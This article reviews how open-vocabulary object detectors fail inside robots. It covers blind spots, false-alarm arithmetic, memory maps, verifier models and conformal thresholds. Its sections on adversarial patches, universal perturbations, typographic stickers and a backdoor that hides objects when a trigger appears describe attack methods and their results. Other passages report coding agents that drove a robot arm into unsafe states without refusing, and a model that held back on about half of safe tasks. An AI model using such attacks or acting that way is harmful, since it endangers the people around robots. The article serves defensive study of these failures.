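| "object on the street" | 9% | 26% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| "obstacle on the street" | 34% | 38% | 14% | 42% | 95% |
| "something on the street" | 44% | 54% | 78% | 33% | 78% |

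When the word "object" in the third prompt was changed to "obstacle", Grounding DINO missed nearly four times as many real objects, but OmDet-Turbo missed half as many. Faster R-CNN, which can detect only a fixed list of object types, missed 79% of the real objects.

An empty answer from a detector can be weak evidence that nothing is there. With the prompt "object", YOLO-World found 22 of the 179 real obstacles and returned no other boxes, so its answer was empty for 157 photographs that each showed an obstacle on the road.

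Grounding DINO missed only 7% of the obstacles with its best prompt, but it also returned about 14 other boxes per photograph. Many of these probably surround real but unlabelled things, such as fallen leaves. A robot would never move if it stopped for every box, but ignoring most of them might mean ignoring the obstacle too.

### Blind spots

The misses were concentrated in certain scenes. Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the painted collection with slightly different generator settings. Although the objects differed between versions, scenes with many misses in one version also had many in the others, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher.

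To separate the effect of the scene from that of the object's position, researchers painted 2,000 objects into each of a few scenes, one per image, at random places on the road. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in certain areas of the road. It found nearly every object in some areas of scenes that had looked difficult, and often missed objects in some areas of scenes that had looked easy. The misses still clustered when the researchers painted only robots into street scenes from another collection, NuImages.

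The blind spots moved from scene to scene and changed with the prompt and the detector. This suggests that the local background, such as a shadow or a change in the road surface, causes them more than position in the frame does. Mütze and colleagues conclude that position matters more than the kind of object. The robot experiment shows that position matters when the object stays the same, but it does not measure how much the kind of object matters.

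The clusters mean that a robot's misses in successive frames are unlikely to be independent. If neither the camera nor the child has moved, ten frames without a detection may give the robot little more information than one.

### What can painted objects show about real ones?

Objects painted into an image by a generator may be harder or easier to detect than real ones. They might be easier because the generator leaves visible edges. Mütze and colleagues tested this with Grounding DINO by pasting plain ovals onto the road. It detected 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, so a sharp outline can be enough to trigger a detection. But it detected only one of 16 pasted patches of road surface and none of 21 areas where the generator had painted over an object with plain background. Traces of the generator alone therefore don't seem to explain the detections, although the last two samples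 are small.

The painted objects might also seem harder to detect than they are, because the study compares each detection with the box of the original object, which the painted object may not fill. With the prompt "object on the street", lowering the IoU requirement from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the area under Grounding DINO's precision-recall curve from 0.34 to 0.55 for painted objects, but only from 0.36 to 0.38 for real ones, so some of the recorded misses must have been detections with a poorly fitting box.

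Results on the painted scenes predicted results on the difficult real scenes only moderately well, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61. Painted scenes are an easy way to find places where a detector may have a blind spot, and Mütze and colleagues suggest putting real objects in those places next. Painted scenes can't be used to measure how often a detector misses real obstacles.

### Patches that hide a person

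An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed to make a model fail. Liang and colleagues tested patches on the torsos of people in photographs, with a separate patch for each detector. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and added the patches digitally. They counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch, to exclude failures caused by covering the torso.

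The patches caused the detector to return either no box or a "person" box in the wrong place, sometimes around the patch itself.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs: no box | Ordinary photographs: wrong place | Driving images: no box | Driving images: wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | 49% | 14% | 9% | 53% |
| Grounding DINO-B | 30% | 25% | 1% | 39% |
| YOLO-World | 16% | 3% | 22% | 3% |

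Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than an empty answer because the rest of the system can at least notice the empty answer. That is true if the system expects a person to be there. But a robot programmed to light the stove when the detector finds no person has no reason to treat an empty answer as an error, whereas a misplaced "person" box would probably make it wait.

They tested no defences or printed patches. Physical attacks have worked on detectors with a fixed list of classes. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that suppressed YOLOv3's detections on a live webcam, even of objects far from the patch. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), reports that a 40-centimetre printed patch hid the person holding it from YOLOv2. These results make a physical attack on an open-vocabulary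 detector plausible, but they don't show how well one would work.

### Faint changes to the whole image

Two attacks on SAM 3 each add one fixed, faint pattern to every image, whatever the scene or prompt. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026), the pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and reduced SAM 3's average mask AP over five collections from 59.4 to 18.7. The attacker needed full access to SAM 3 but none to SAM 3.1, where the same pattern reduced AP from 45.8 to 13.7.

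*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. With text prompts on video, the attacks reduced the average overlap (IoU) between SAM 3's masks and the correct ones from 68% to zero.

Altering frames of a video can make SAM 3 less accurate on later, unaltered frames, because it carries information forward from earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues altered the first 14 frames of a clip, average precision (AP) on the untouched 15th frame was 43.6, compared with 53.9 in an unaltered clip.

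Both attacks were digital, so an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the model. An intruder with that much control could do a lot of other harm. For most robots, the attacks are better evidence that the model is fragile than that such an attack is likely.

The defences the researchers tried did not help much. Retraining SAM 3's final stages on altered images raised AP under the original attack from 18.7 to only 20.8. Combining several wordings of the prompt reduced AP on untouched images from 59.4 to 16.6. This drop may have occurred because one of the wordings began with "a photo of", which can make SAM 3 return nothing. Discarding unstable detections in video reduced the effect of the attack but also removed many correct detections. Zhou and colleagues tried distorting the images and removing parts of the network, but both harmed normal performance without stopping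 the attack.

### Misleading text in the scene

Models that learn from images and captions can respond to words that appear in a picture. Iranmanesh and Liu placed a sticker with the name of the requested object in a simulated home, where the robot would see it before the real object. An attacker could do this with access to the room but not to the model. In 40 of the 59 tasks that the robot normally completed at least up to the final placement, it picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker.

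The result does not apply directly to most detectors in use, because the researchers had added a CLIP classifier that could overrule the robot's own detector, Detic. They say that Detic alone is not vulnerable to such text. There is some evidence that text can mislead a detector built on CLIP. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), text added digitally inside the boxes of COCO and LVIS objects misled RegionCLIP. Adding a learned token before each class name reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

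Misleading text mainly causes false detections, but it can also cause a miss. If a robot looking for a cup records a sticker with the word "cup" on it as the cup, it may stop searching before it finds the real one.

### Backdoored models

A backdoored model works normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) showed that tampering with a small part of the training data could make conventional detectors overlook objects when the trigger was present.

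Raj and Arora studied a version of this threat for Grounding DINO and GLIP. Their attacker is a contractor with full access to the model, whom a team hires to adapt the detector to the team's images. The researchers digitally added the trigger, a patch one tenth of the object's width and height.

On a collection of vehicle images, the adapted Grounding DINO had an AP of 83.5 for buses without the trigger and 6.8 with it. The original detector had scored 78.5, so a team that tested only on images without the trigger would have concluded that the contractor had improved the detector. The trigger's effect varied between collections. For one class in the aerial images, it reduced AP only from 39.8 to 35.2.

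Raj and Arora also report success rates of 90% to 100% for making objects disappear, but warn against relying on them. The success rate is also high when a detector rarely finds the object in the first place, so the fall in AP is better evidence.

The researchers tested defences against a related backdoor, which makes the detector label other vehicles as buses. Blanking out half the image reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 63%, but cut normal AP from 64.9 to 43.9. A tool for masking suspicious patches did not help against a simpler trigger. Changing the prompt from "bus" to "a bus" reduced the success rate to 4%, while "buses" reduced it only to 71%. They suspect that the backdoor had become tied to one exact wording, and that a more careful attacker could avoid this weakness.

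Other work on backdoors concerns conventional detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) cites a physical-world attack that caused false reports and missed objects. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one earlier method for discovering backdoors fails unless the attack turns one specific class into another, and a second works only for detectors that propose regions before classifying them.

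## What happens when an agent acts on the answer?

Whether the cause is a blind spot, an adversarial patch or a backdoor, the rest of the robot receives either a box that should not be there or no box at all. How much harm this causes depends on what the robot stores, what it does next and whether it looks again.

### From one frame to a closed gripper

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that uses a 3D map of the room. To build the map, a person first films the room with a phone that records colour, depth and camera position. An open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT, searches every frame for a long list of household objects, and SAM turns its boxes into masks. The program then uses the depth measurements to place each masked object on the map, which is made of 5-centimetre cubes. Each cube stores the average CLIP vector of all the detections that fell on it,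 weighted by their confidence scores.

Suppose OK-Robot's detector mistook a white candle on a shelf for a cup, and the robot's map stored a vector resembling "cup" at that spot. Later somebody asks for the cup, which is in the dishwasher. The robot turns the word into a vector and picks the cube in the map that matches it best. No minimum match is required, so the map always returns a destination, given as coordinates without a score. The robot drives there, photographs the shelf, computes possible grips and keeps those inside a mask that a second text-prompted model draws for "cup". The robot doesn't check the object again, so if the second model also accepts the candle, the gripper closes on it. The robot then carries the candle to where the cup was supposed to go, because it has no step for detecting errors. OK-Robot dates from 2024, but according to the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied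 Intelligence* (2026), current demonstrations still offer no general guarantee of calibrated perception or of recovery from unexpected failures.

The mistake about the candle lasts as long as the map. OK-Robot never updates its map after the first scan, so even a correct entry becomes wrong when somebody moves the object. *RoboRAM* (2026) reports that after a person had moved an object for them, robots with outdated memories repeated the step and closed their grippers where the object used to be.

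*DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a map made of cubes that the program updates as the room changes. When the depth camera sees through a cube to a surface behind it, the cube must be empty, and the program deletes it if it is within two metres. The researchers tested DynaMem and OK-Robot with 30 fetch requests in three rooms where they kept moving things. DynaMem completed 70% of the requests and OK-Robot completed 30%. OK-Robot failed to find a moved object in 53.3% of the trials, compared with 6.7% for DynaMem.

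Depth measurements only remove entries for objects that are gone. The candle is still on the shelf, so the depth readings match the map and its entry stays. DynaMem guards against wrong entries with a second check. When someone asks for an object, the program finds the best-matching place, runs OWLv2 on the latest image of it, and answers "object not found" if OWLv2 returns nothing. If the program couldn't give that answer, a request for a red cup could send the robot to a blue one. On recorded data from nine environments, removing the check lowered the success rate from 70.6% to 59.2%, while never deleting anything from the map lowered it only to 67.8%.

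Other maps delete an object when the detector fails to find it. *LOST-3DSG* (2026) deletes only objects that should have been in view, so a cup stays in the map when someone is standing in front of it. A miss can also keep a returned object out of the map. In *DGSG-Mind* (2026), a robot updated its map correctly in 43 of 50 trials. In one case, a controller disappeared from a scene and later came back, but YOLO-World missed it in a single view after its return, so the map still had no controller. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) treats deletion as a trade-off between keeping entries too long and removing them too early, and estimates each object's chance of still being there at the next visit.

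### Why most alarms about a rare hazard are false

A "dog" report is less likely to be right when few images contain a dog, and hazards are usually much rarer than dogs. Suppose 1% of a robot's views contain a gas bottle, and the detector reports it in 90% of those views. It also falsely reports one in 5% of the other views. Out of 10,000 views, 100 contain the bottle, which gives 90 correct alarms. The remaining 9,900 give 495 false ones, so 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

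Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that never missed the bottle would raise the share from 15% to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share to 48%, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise the share to 90%.

An alarm raises the chance that a gas bottle is present from 1% to 15%. That is enough to justify having the robot stop and look more carefully, but not enough to justify evacuating the building. An empty answer lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%, because the detector has missed a bottle in only 10 of 9,415 empty answers.

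False alarms also accumulate. If each view of a room without the hazard has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent views is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A robot that takes one such view per second and stops at every alarm would almost certainly stop needlessly within two minutes.

But false alarms in successive frames, like misses, are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 100 frames show only five places, with 20 frames of each, and the detector gives the same answer for all 20 frames of a place. There are then five chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The average number of false alarms is still five, but they come in runs of 20.

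If errors repeat from frame to frame, fewer robots would meet a false alarm than if errors were independent, but those that did would see it "confirmed" again and again. A team might require three alarms in a row before the robot reacts. This would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about one in 8,000 if the frames were independent, but leave it at 5% if they were identical. Some maps use a similar rule. In *Online Object-Level Semantic Mapping for Quadrupeds in Real-World Environments* (2025), an object enters long-term memory only after several sightings at about the same position within a short interval. The rule removes boxes that appear for only one frame. It would probably not remove a coat that looks like a child from the doorway, because the robot would likely still be in the doorway for all the sightings.

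Repeated misses have the same weakness. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a robot returned six times to each of eight places where a remembered object was still standing, and a vision-language model judged whether it was there. A rule that deleted a memory entry only after six misses would have deleted three of the eight entries, all for a blue chair. If each judgement had been a coin toss, six misses in a row would have happened at about one place in 64.

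An agent can check a detection more accurately with frames that look different from one another than with only the most recent ones. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to judge whether an object found by Grounded SAM was the one the robot wanted, answering yes, no or "uncertain". The model's judgements were correct 80.7% of the time with only the latest frame, 83.5% with the last four frames, and 86.1% with four frames chosen because they looked different.

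### Searching a robot's memory

A robot that has toured a home can answer a request such as "Where are the scissors?" by searching the hundreds of images it has stored. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested how often such a search correctly concludes that an object is absent. They used eight apartments from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, with 100 to 1,000 images of each. They wrote 100 requests for each apartment, about 30% of which named something that was not there.

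The simplest method runs SAM 3 on every image and picks the one with the highest score. The alternatives first retrieve five images, which takes less than a tenth of a second. They do this by comparing the request either with CLIP's vector for each image or with captions that a language model, Gemma 3, wrote in advance. Then either SAM 3 checks the five images, or Gemma 3 reads their captions, with or without SAM 3's scores. The program can also answer that the object is absent, except in two baseline versions that always return the best match.

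| Method | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 reads five captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| SAM 3 on five images retrieved by CLIP | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| SAM 3 on five images retrieved by caption | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 reads five captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |

The language model without SAM 3 almost never concluded that an object was absent, partly because Paul and colleagues allowed it to guess. A caption cannot list everything in a picture, so when one mentioned a kitchen sink, the model could infer that there was probably dish soap too. This guess helps if the soap is there, but otherwise it leads to a confident false report. A larger model might be more careful, but it still couldn't check what the caption left out.

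SAM 3 made fewer false reports with five images than with all of them because it had fewer opportunities. A single false report anywhere in the apartment makes the exhaustive search wrong. If SAM 3 makes a false report on a fraction f of images, and the images are independent, the probability that it correctly returns nothing on all n images is (1 − f)ⁿ. A specificity of 67.6% then corresponds to a false-report rate of only 0.04% per image over 1,000 images, or 0.4% over 100.

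At those rates, five images picked at random would have given a specificity of 98% or more. The measured values of 92.5% and 83.3% are lower, so retrieval seems to select the images most likely to cause false detections by SAM 3. For example, a search for absent scissors may return an image of a drawer of knives. CLIP's five images were also often consecutive frames of the same view, while the caption search returned images from more varied parts of the apartment.

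The caption method with SAM 3 has the best specificity but misses many objects. If retrieval does not return a picture of the scissors, SAM 3 cannot detect them. In 100 requests, 70 for present objects and 30 for absent ones, this method would correctly report about 28 absences but fail to find about 25 of the present objects. Most of those failures must have been empty answers, since 93.6% of the images it did return were right. Nearly half of its "not found" answers could therefore be wrong. This may be acceptable for a robot that only needs to avoid pointless trips, but not for one that must establish that a room contains no gas bottle.

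The kind of request matters too. When SAM 3 ran on every image, its recall was 92% for short names such as "microwave" but much lower for longer requests such as "backpack by the couch". With five retrieved images, recall fell by 17 to 19 points on these longer requests. The methods in which Gemma 3 made the final choice did about equally well on both kinds of request.

Paul and colleagues then tried the methods on a small wheeled robot in a university building. It drove through about 150 square metres of corridor and rooms for 15 minutes and stored about 450 images. The researchers made 36 requests, 15 of them for absent objects. During the live run, the robot used CLIP and SAM 3, which took about two seconds per request, while searching every image took three minutes. CLIP's top two matches for a chair painted like an American flag were wrong, but SAM 3 rejected both and accepted the third.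 For a poster titled "17 Equations", the right image was not among CLIP's first 20 results, but it came first when the researchers searched by caption.

They scored the other methods afterwards on the same images. Retrieval by caption followed by SAM 3 again did best, finding 18 of the 21 objects that were present and falsely reporting one of the 15 that were absent. This is encouraging, but 15 requests for absent objects are too few to show that false reports are rare.

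Some of the published percentages also appear inconsistent with the reported counts. One error in 15 is a specificity of 93.3%, but the paper gives 94.1%, which is 16 out of 17. The calculation seems to include some requests for objects that were present. In the apartment results, every recall figure is a multiple of 1/69, which suggests the results cover about 100 requests rather than 800. If so, the precision figures imply 12 false reports for the exhaustive search and three for the caption method with SAM 3. Both tests rank these two methods in the same order, so the advantage of retrieval is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

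### Where searching and fetching go wrong

Researchers who test complete robots sort the failed runs by cause, and the table below shows the results for two simulated search systems and two real robots that fetch things. Wu and colleagues analysed the failures of VLFM, which searches unfamiliar homes for an object such as a bed. PreNav, from *Decide Before You Move* (2026), plans a search route around the furniture before it moves. The DynaMem figures come from two flats in New York, where the robot had more trouble than in the laboratory.

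| System | Runs | Success | Wrong object, or target missed | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM, search | 1,000 | 63.6% | 33.2% | 3.2% |
| PreNav, search | 600 | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| OK-Robot, fetching | 171 | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| DynaMem, fetching | 17 | 53% | 12% | 35% |

In search tasks, where the robot only has to stop near the right object, most failures are recognition errors. With VLFM, the robot stopped at the wrong object in 19.4% of all runs, and in 13.8% it found a real target but then rejected or abandoned it. PreNav, which used a conventional detector, Mask R-CNN, identified the wrong target in 19.2% of runs. In the remaining failures, 5.0% of runs, it never detected the target, sometimes because the robot's route did not pass it.

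OK-Robot has to grasp objects as well as find them. Its most common single failure was retrieving the wrong object from its map (9.3% of runs), followed by unsuitable grips (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). The wording of the request also mattered, since "grey eye glass box" failed where "grey eyeglass box" succeeded. When the researchers tidied the rooms and left out ambiguous objects, navigation failures fell from 15% to 4% and grasping failures from 25% to 13%. Success rates multiply across steps, so if finding, grasping and placing each succeeded 80% of the time, only 51% of runs would succeed.

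These shares do not show how much a better detector would help, because an early error can hide a later one. Adding CLOSER's checks to VLFM cut failures due to wrong objects and rejected targets from 33.2% to 15.7% of runs, but success rose only from 63.6% to 66.1%. Many robots that no longer stopped at the wrong object, such as a sofa instead of a bed, later ran out of time, hit something or never found the target, and other failures rose from 3.2% to 18.2%.

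*Decide Before You Move* measured the detector's contribution more directly by replacing it, using six kinds of object, such as chairs and refrigerators. PreNav succeeded in 59.5% of runs with Mask R-CNN, 63.3% with SAM 3, and 81.7% with labels taken directly from the simulator. Nearly perfect recognition therefore raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points over SAM 3. The advantage of SAM 3 over Mask R-CNN is less certain, since PreNav apparently reached 64.3% with Mask R-CNN when the threshold was 0.7 instead of 0.3. For books, bottles, clocks and cups, SAM 3 did worse than the older Mask R-CNN, with 11.8% success against 21.2%.

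Even the simulator's labels gave only 47.0% on those four, partly because the simulator and the scoring program used different annotations. In one building, the scoring program's annotations included a clock that was missing from the simulator's labels, so a robot relying on those labels could never find it.

Annotation errors also affect other breakdowns of failures. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) counts 19.7% of runs in one set of simulated buildings and 8.8% in another as stops at the wrong object, but some of those objects were correct targets that were unlabelled. In *BeliefMapNav* (2025), false and missed detections account for 48% of failures, and targets on another floor account for 37%. In *OpenFrontier* (2026), false detections and running out of steps were the two most common failures on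 all three benchmarks.

Most of these searches took place in simulation, where the mix of errors may differ from that in a real building. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) lists the causes of failure for the same system in both settings. Wrong and missed detections made up 60% of the causes on the real robot and 43% in simulation, where planning and steering problems were the largest single cause. The real robot often mistook posters for direction signs and wasted time reading them. But the percentages are consistent with only about 15 recorded causes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

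### A map of possible dangers

In the navigation system of Oh and colleagues, every hazard that GPT-4o names and Grounded Edge SAM locates raises the cost of travelling nearby. If the hazard has an anxiety score of a, out of three, the cost at a distance d is

(a / 3) × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how far the effect spreads and grows with the score. Where several hazards overlap, the map keeps the highest cost. Walls and other solid obstacles have a cost of 1, which the robot treats as impassable.

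A hazard with a score of 3 also has a cost of 1 at its centre, falling to 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at twice that distance. If the detector puts such a hazard in the wrong place, the hazard can block a narrow corridor as effectively as a wall. If the detector misses the hazard, the cost there stays at zero unless the depth camera registers an obstacle. A correct observation nearby cannot cancel a false hazard, because the map keeps the highest value.

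Oh and colleagues tested the system in a simulated room, with ten runs in each of three situations. When a danger sign appeared in its path, the robot avoided it as reliably with an ordinary obstacle map as with the new system. In the other two situations, where a door suddenly opened or a seated person might push back a chair, the robot collided in every run when it used the obstacle map, but never when it used the new system. With E2Map, an earlier method that treats a place as riskier only after something has gone wrong there, the robot succeeded in nine of ten runs in each situation.

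The experiment shows that naming hazards before they cause trouble can be useful. It shows much less about the detector, because Oh and colleagues do not report how often it missed a named hazard or marked one that wasn't there. They also built maps from recordings of a real corridor and a snowy path, but no robot used those maps to navigate.

The detector's task in these tests was easy because chairs and doors are common objects. GPT-4o had to judge that somebody might stand up or that a door might open, but the list it gives the detector can leave out some of that judgement. If the list contains only "chair", the detector will mark every chair in view, including the empty ones.

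### Hazards that are not objects

A knife held blade first towards somebody is dangerous in a way that a knife in a drawer is not. A detector prompted with "knife" would ideally return a box in both cases, so the robot cannot use the box to tell them apart.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around situations like this. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, all from generated videos. The hazards include a blade pointing at the person about to receive it and liquid close to electrical equipment. For each task, a model has to choose the right kind of response, such as going ahead, asking a question, taking precautions or calling a human. It also has to explain the risk and propose a suitable next action.

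Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results, with completely correct decisions in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. On single images, it chose the right kind of response in 72.6% of tasks, and in 69.6% it also identified the risk correctly. The drop from 69.6% to 56.1% came mostly from tasks where it identified the risk but proposed an unsuitable action or left out precautions.

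Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly told the robot to go ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for a refusal, a question or precautions. But it also raised false alarms, holding back in 49.2% of the tasks that were safe as they stood. The benchmark contains far more hazards than an ordinary kitchen, so most of the model's warnings might well be unnecessary in real use.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested agents that control a robot arm by writing code. Some of the tasks were normally harmless requests that the scene made dangerous. In one, the user asks the robot to switch on a cooker, but the pot on it is empty. In others, the cloth for wiping a power strip is wet, or the switch the robot is asked to turn on powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. In simulation, the agents reached an unsafe state in 12 to 17 of the 17 tasks of this kind (71% to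 100%), depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. They never refused or asked for confirmation. The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks.

A perfect detector would have helped with only some of these hazards. It would have helped with liquid near electrical equipment, because the robot can measure how far a cup is from a power strip. For the soldering iron, the robot would also need to know that the switch controls the iron and that the desk is wooden. The empty pot and the wet cloth are harder still, because an object's outline and position do not show whether it is empty or wet. The robot would therefore get no warning even if the detector found the cooker, pot, cloth and power strip with high scores.

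## Which checks make an answer safe enough to act on?

A robot can check a detector's answer before acting on it, for example by showing the picture to a second model. The effect depends on how the robot combines the two answers. Suppose it may light the stove only once a child is sitting on the sofa across the room. If it requires both models to detect the child there, it will make fewer false confirmations but overlook the child more often, because either model can miss. When the robot has to make sure that no child is near the stove, it should instead wait if either model detects one. It will then miss fewer children but wait unnecessarily more often, for example when a model mistakes a coat for a child.

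### A second model

Carion and colleagues built two "AI verifiers" to check the masks in SAM 3's training data, and also measured how much these verifiers improve SAM 3's own answers. Both are versions of Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, fine-tuned on human annotators' decisions. The mask verifier checks one mask at a time and rejects it if it is badly drawn or doesn't fit the phrase. The exhaustivity verifier is given the picture with a box around each object that SAM 3 found, and checks whether any are missing. If there are no boxes, the answer "nothing is missing" means that the object is absent, so one minus the probability of that answer serves as a presence score.

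| System, masks on SA-Co/Gold | MCC | Localisation F1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| With the exhaustivity verifier's presence score | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| With the mask verifier as well | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| Humans (estimate) | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from replacing SAM 3's presence score. Localisation also improves with the same candidate masks, probably because a low presence score can push a good region below the threshold. This verifier can therefore recover missed objects as well as prevent false reports. The mask verifier can only delete masks, so it can't recover missed objects and may cause new misses.

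The verifiers were trained on data from the same annotation process that produced the benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on a robot's own images. On new kinds of images, the mask verifier usually matched human annotators without further training, but the exhaustivity verifier was typically worse than humans until it was trained on a few thousand examples of the new kind. A robot that needs confirmation that nothing was missed depends on the exhaustivity verifier, so its team should expect to collect those examples.

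Checking detections with a second model doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to reject doubtful detections, there were fewer wrong labels, but AP50 fell. A large vision-language model is also slower than the detector. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200 processor, while even small vision-language models often take half a second or more.

### When both models make the same mistake

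The benefit of a second model depends on how often it is wrong about the pictures that fool the first. In the earlier example of a rare gas bottle, 10,000 views gave 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Suppose a second model confirms 95% of the correct alarms and a share q of the false ones. The share of confirmed alarms that are correct is then

85.5 / (85.5 + 495q).

If q is 4%, about 81% of the confirmed alarms are correct. If q is 60%, only 22% are correct, compared with 15% without the second model. In both cases, the robot ignores four or five bottles that the detector found.

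Tests of vision-language models have produced values near both of these. *DASH* describes an automatic search for photographs in which such a model reports an absent object. For each object name, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of the search uses these descriptions directly. Another generates images from them and adjusts each one until the vision-language model answers "yes" while OWLv2 gives the object a low score.

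The program then searches billions of web images for similar photographs. It keeps those for which the vision-language model answers "yes" and OWLv2 gives a score below 0.1. Finally, it retrieves more photographs like these to see whether the mistake repeats. For 380 objects and three models, the search found over 950,000 images in about 19,000 clusters. PaliGemma, for example, reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a leopard in pictures of beads.

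Many of these mistakes also occur in other models, especially closely related ones. Of the images that fooled one version of LLaVA-NeXT, about two thirds also fooled a version with the same image encoder but a different language model. Only about 15% fooled Llama 3.2's vision model. The related version is more likely to answer "yes" whether or not the object is there, which explains part of the difference.

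The researchers also built a benchmark from images in which two models had reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. Three other models wrongly answered "yes" for 40% to 59% of these images, compared with 3% to 5% of absent objects in the POPE benchmark. GPT-4o-mini did so for 23% of the new benchmark's images. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may make fewer such errors, but an average error rate will still understate how often a second model fails on images that another model has already gotten wrong.

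OWLv2 did fairly well as a check on PaliGemma. People examined 3,800 of the images for which PaliGemma's output was "yes" but OWLv2 did not report the object. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so OWLv2 was right in about 87%. However, the search discards every image in which OWLv2 also reports the object, so it cannot show how often both models are wrong together, which is when a robot relying on both would be misled.

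A robotics team can measure q directly by running the second model on a few hundred of its detector's false alarms. A second model is more promising if its image encoder and training data differ from the detector's. Attention sinks and other changes inside the detector take less time, but the robot still relies on a single model.

### A second look

Another viewpoint helps with errors that depend on the view. A coat that looks like a child from the doorway may look like a coat from beside the chair, and a cup hidden behind the kettle may come into sight. CLOSER's checks on the objects a robot had found were most accurate when the frames looked different from one another. Getting another view takes time and movement, and the robot may have to approach the thing it is unsure about.

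Waiting for more frames from the same place is easier but removes fewer errors. In video, SAM 3 delays its output by 15 frames, or about half a second, and drops a newly found object unless it detects the object in at least half of those frames. Like other rules that require repeated sightings, this will probably not prevent the coat error. The delay also applies to correct detections, so a child running at two metres per second covers about a metre before SAM 3 reports them.

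Depth and contact sensors fail for different reasons than a detector does, so they are good candidates for checking its answers. A depth camera can show that the "child" on the fridge door is flat and therefore a photograph. A force sensor in the robot's wrist can distinguish an empty pot from a full one. However, depth cameras often fail on glass, and a force sensor requires the robot to touch or lift the object. Few studies seem to measure how much these sensors reduce an open-vocabulary detector's errors.

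Asking a person adds knowledge that no sensor has, but the robot may have to ask too many questions. If the robot in the gas-bottle example took one view per second and asked about every alarm, it would ask 585 questions in less than three hours, or one every 17 seconds. A second model with a q of 4% would cut that to about 105. The robot would still not ask about the ten bottles the detector missed, because a miss raises no alarm.

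*CoSMO* (2026) describes a navigation system that learns about new kinds of hazard from an expert, whose answers may arrive late. The system started with none of the hazard categories and discovered them along the way. Even so, in 2,195 simulated episodes, it reduced "semantic collisions", which involve objects that are hazardous because of what they are, by 61.6% compared with a system that considers only the shapes of obstacles. The researchers also ran it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The simulated comparison shows that knowing what the obstacles are is useful, but it doesn't separate the expert's contribution from that of the rest of the system, which includes a statistical method for setting safety margins.

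### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

That method belongs to the same family as conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average error rate on new images below a limit. For example, a team might want its robot to miss at most 5% of the children beside the stove.

1. The team collects n pictures from the robot's camera, each showing a child beside the stove.
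2. For every possible threshold t, it gives picture i a loss Lᵢ(t), which is 1 if the detector misses the child and 0 if it finds the child. Other losses between 0 and 1 would also work, as long as they never fall when the threshold rises.
3. It chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit, here 0.05.

The extra 1 stands for the next picture, which the formula counts as a miss in advance. With 199 pictures, the top of the fraction can be at most 10, so the chosen threshold can miss at most nine of the 199 children. With 19 pictures it cannot miss any, and with fewer than 19 no threshold qualifies.

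We can see why this works by pooling the n pictures with the next one. Let t* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over the pool is at most α. The next picture's true loss cannot exceed 1, so the team's threshold is never higher than t*. If the pictures are equally likely to have arrived in any order, each is equally likely to be the next one, so the next picture's expected loss at t* is at most α. Its expected loss at the team's threshold is no higher.

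The limit applies to the average miss rate, so a detector that misses 1% of children by day and 25% at night still meets a 5% limit if one picture in six was taken at night. The assumption about order also fails when the robot moves to a home unlike the ones in the pictures.

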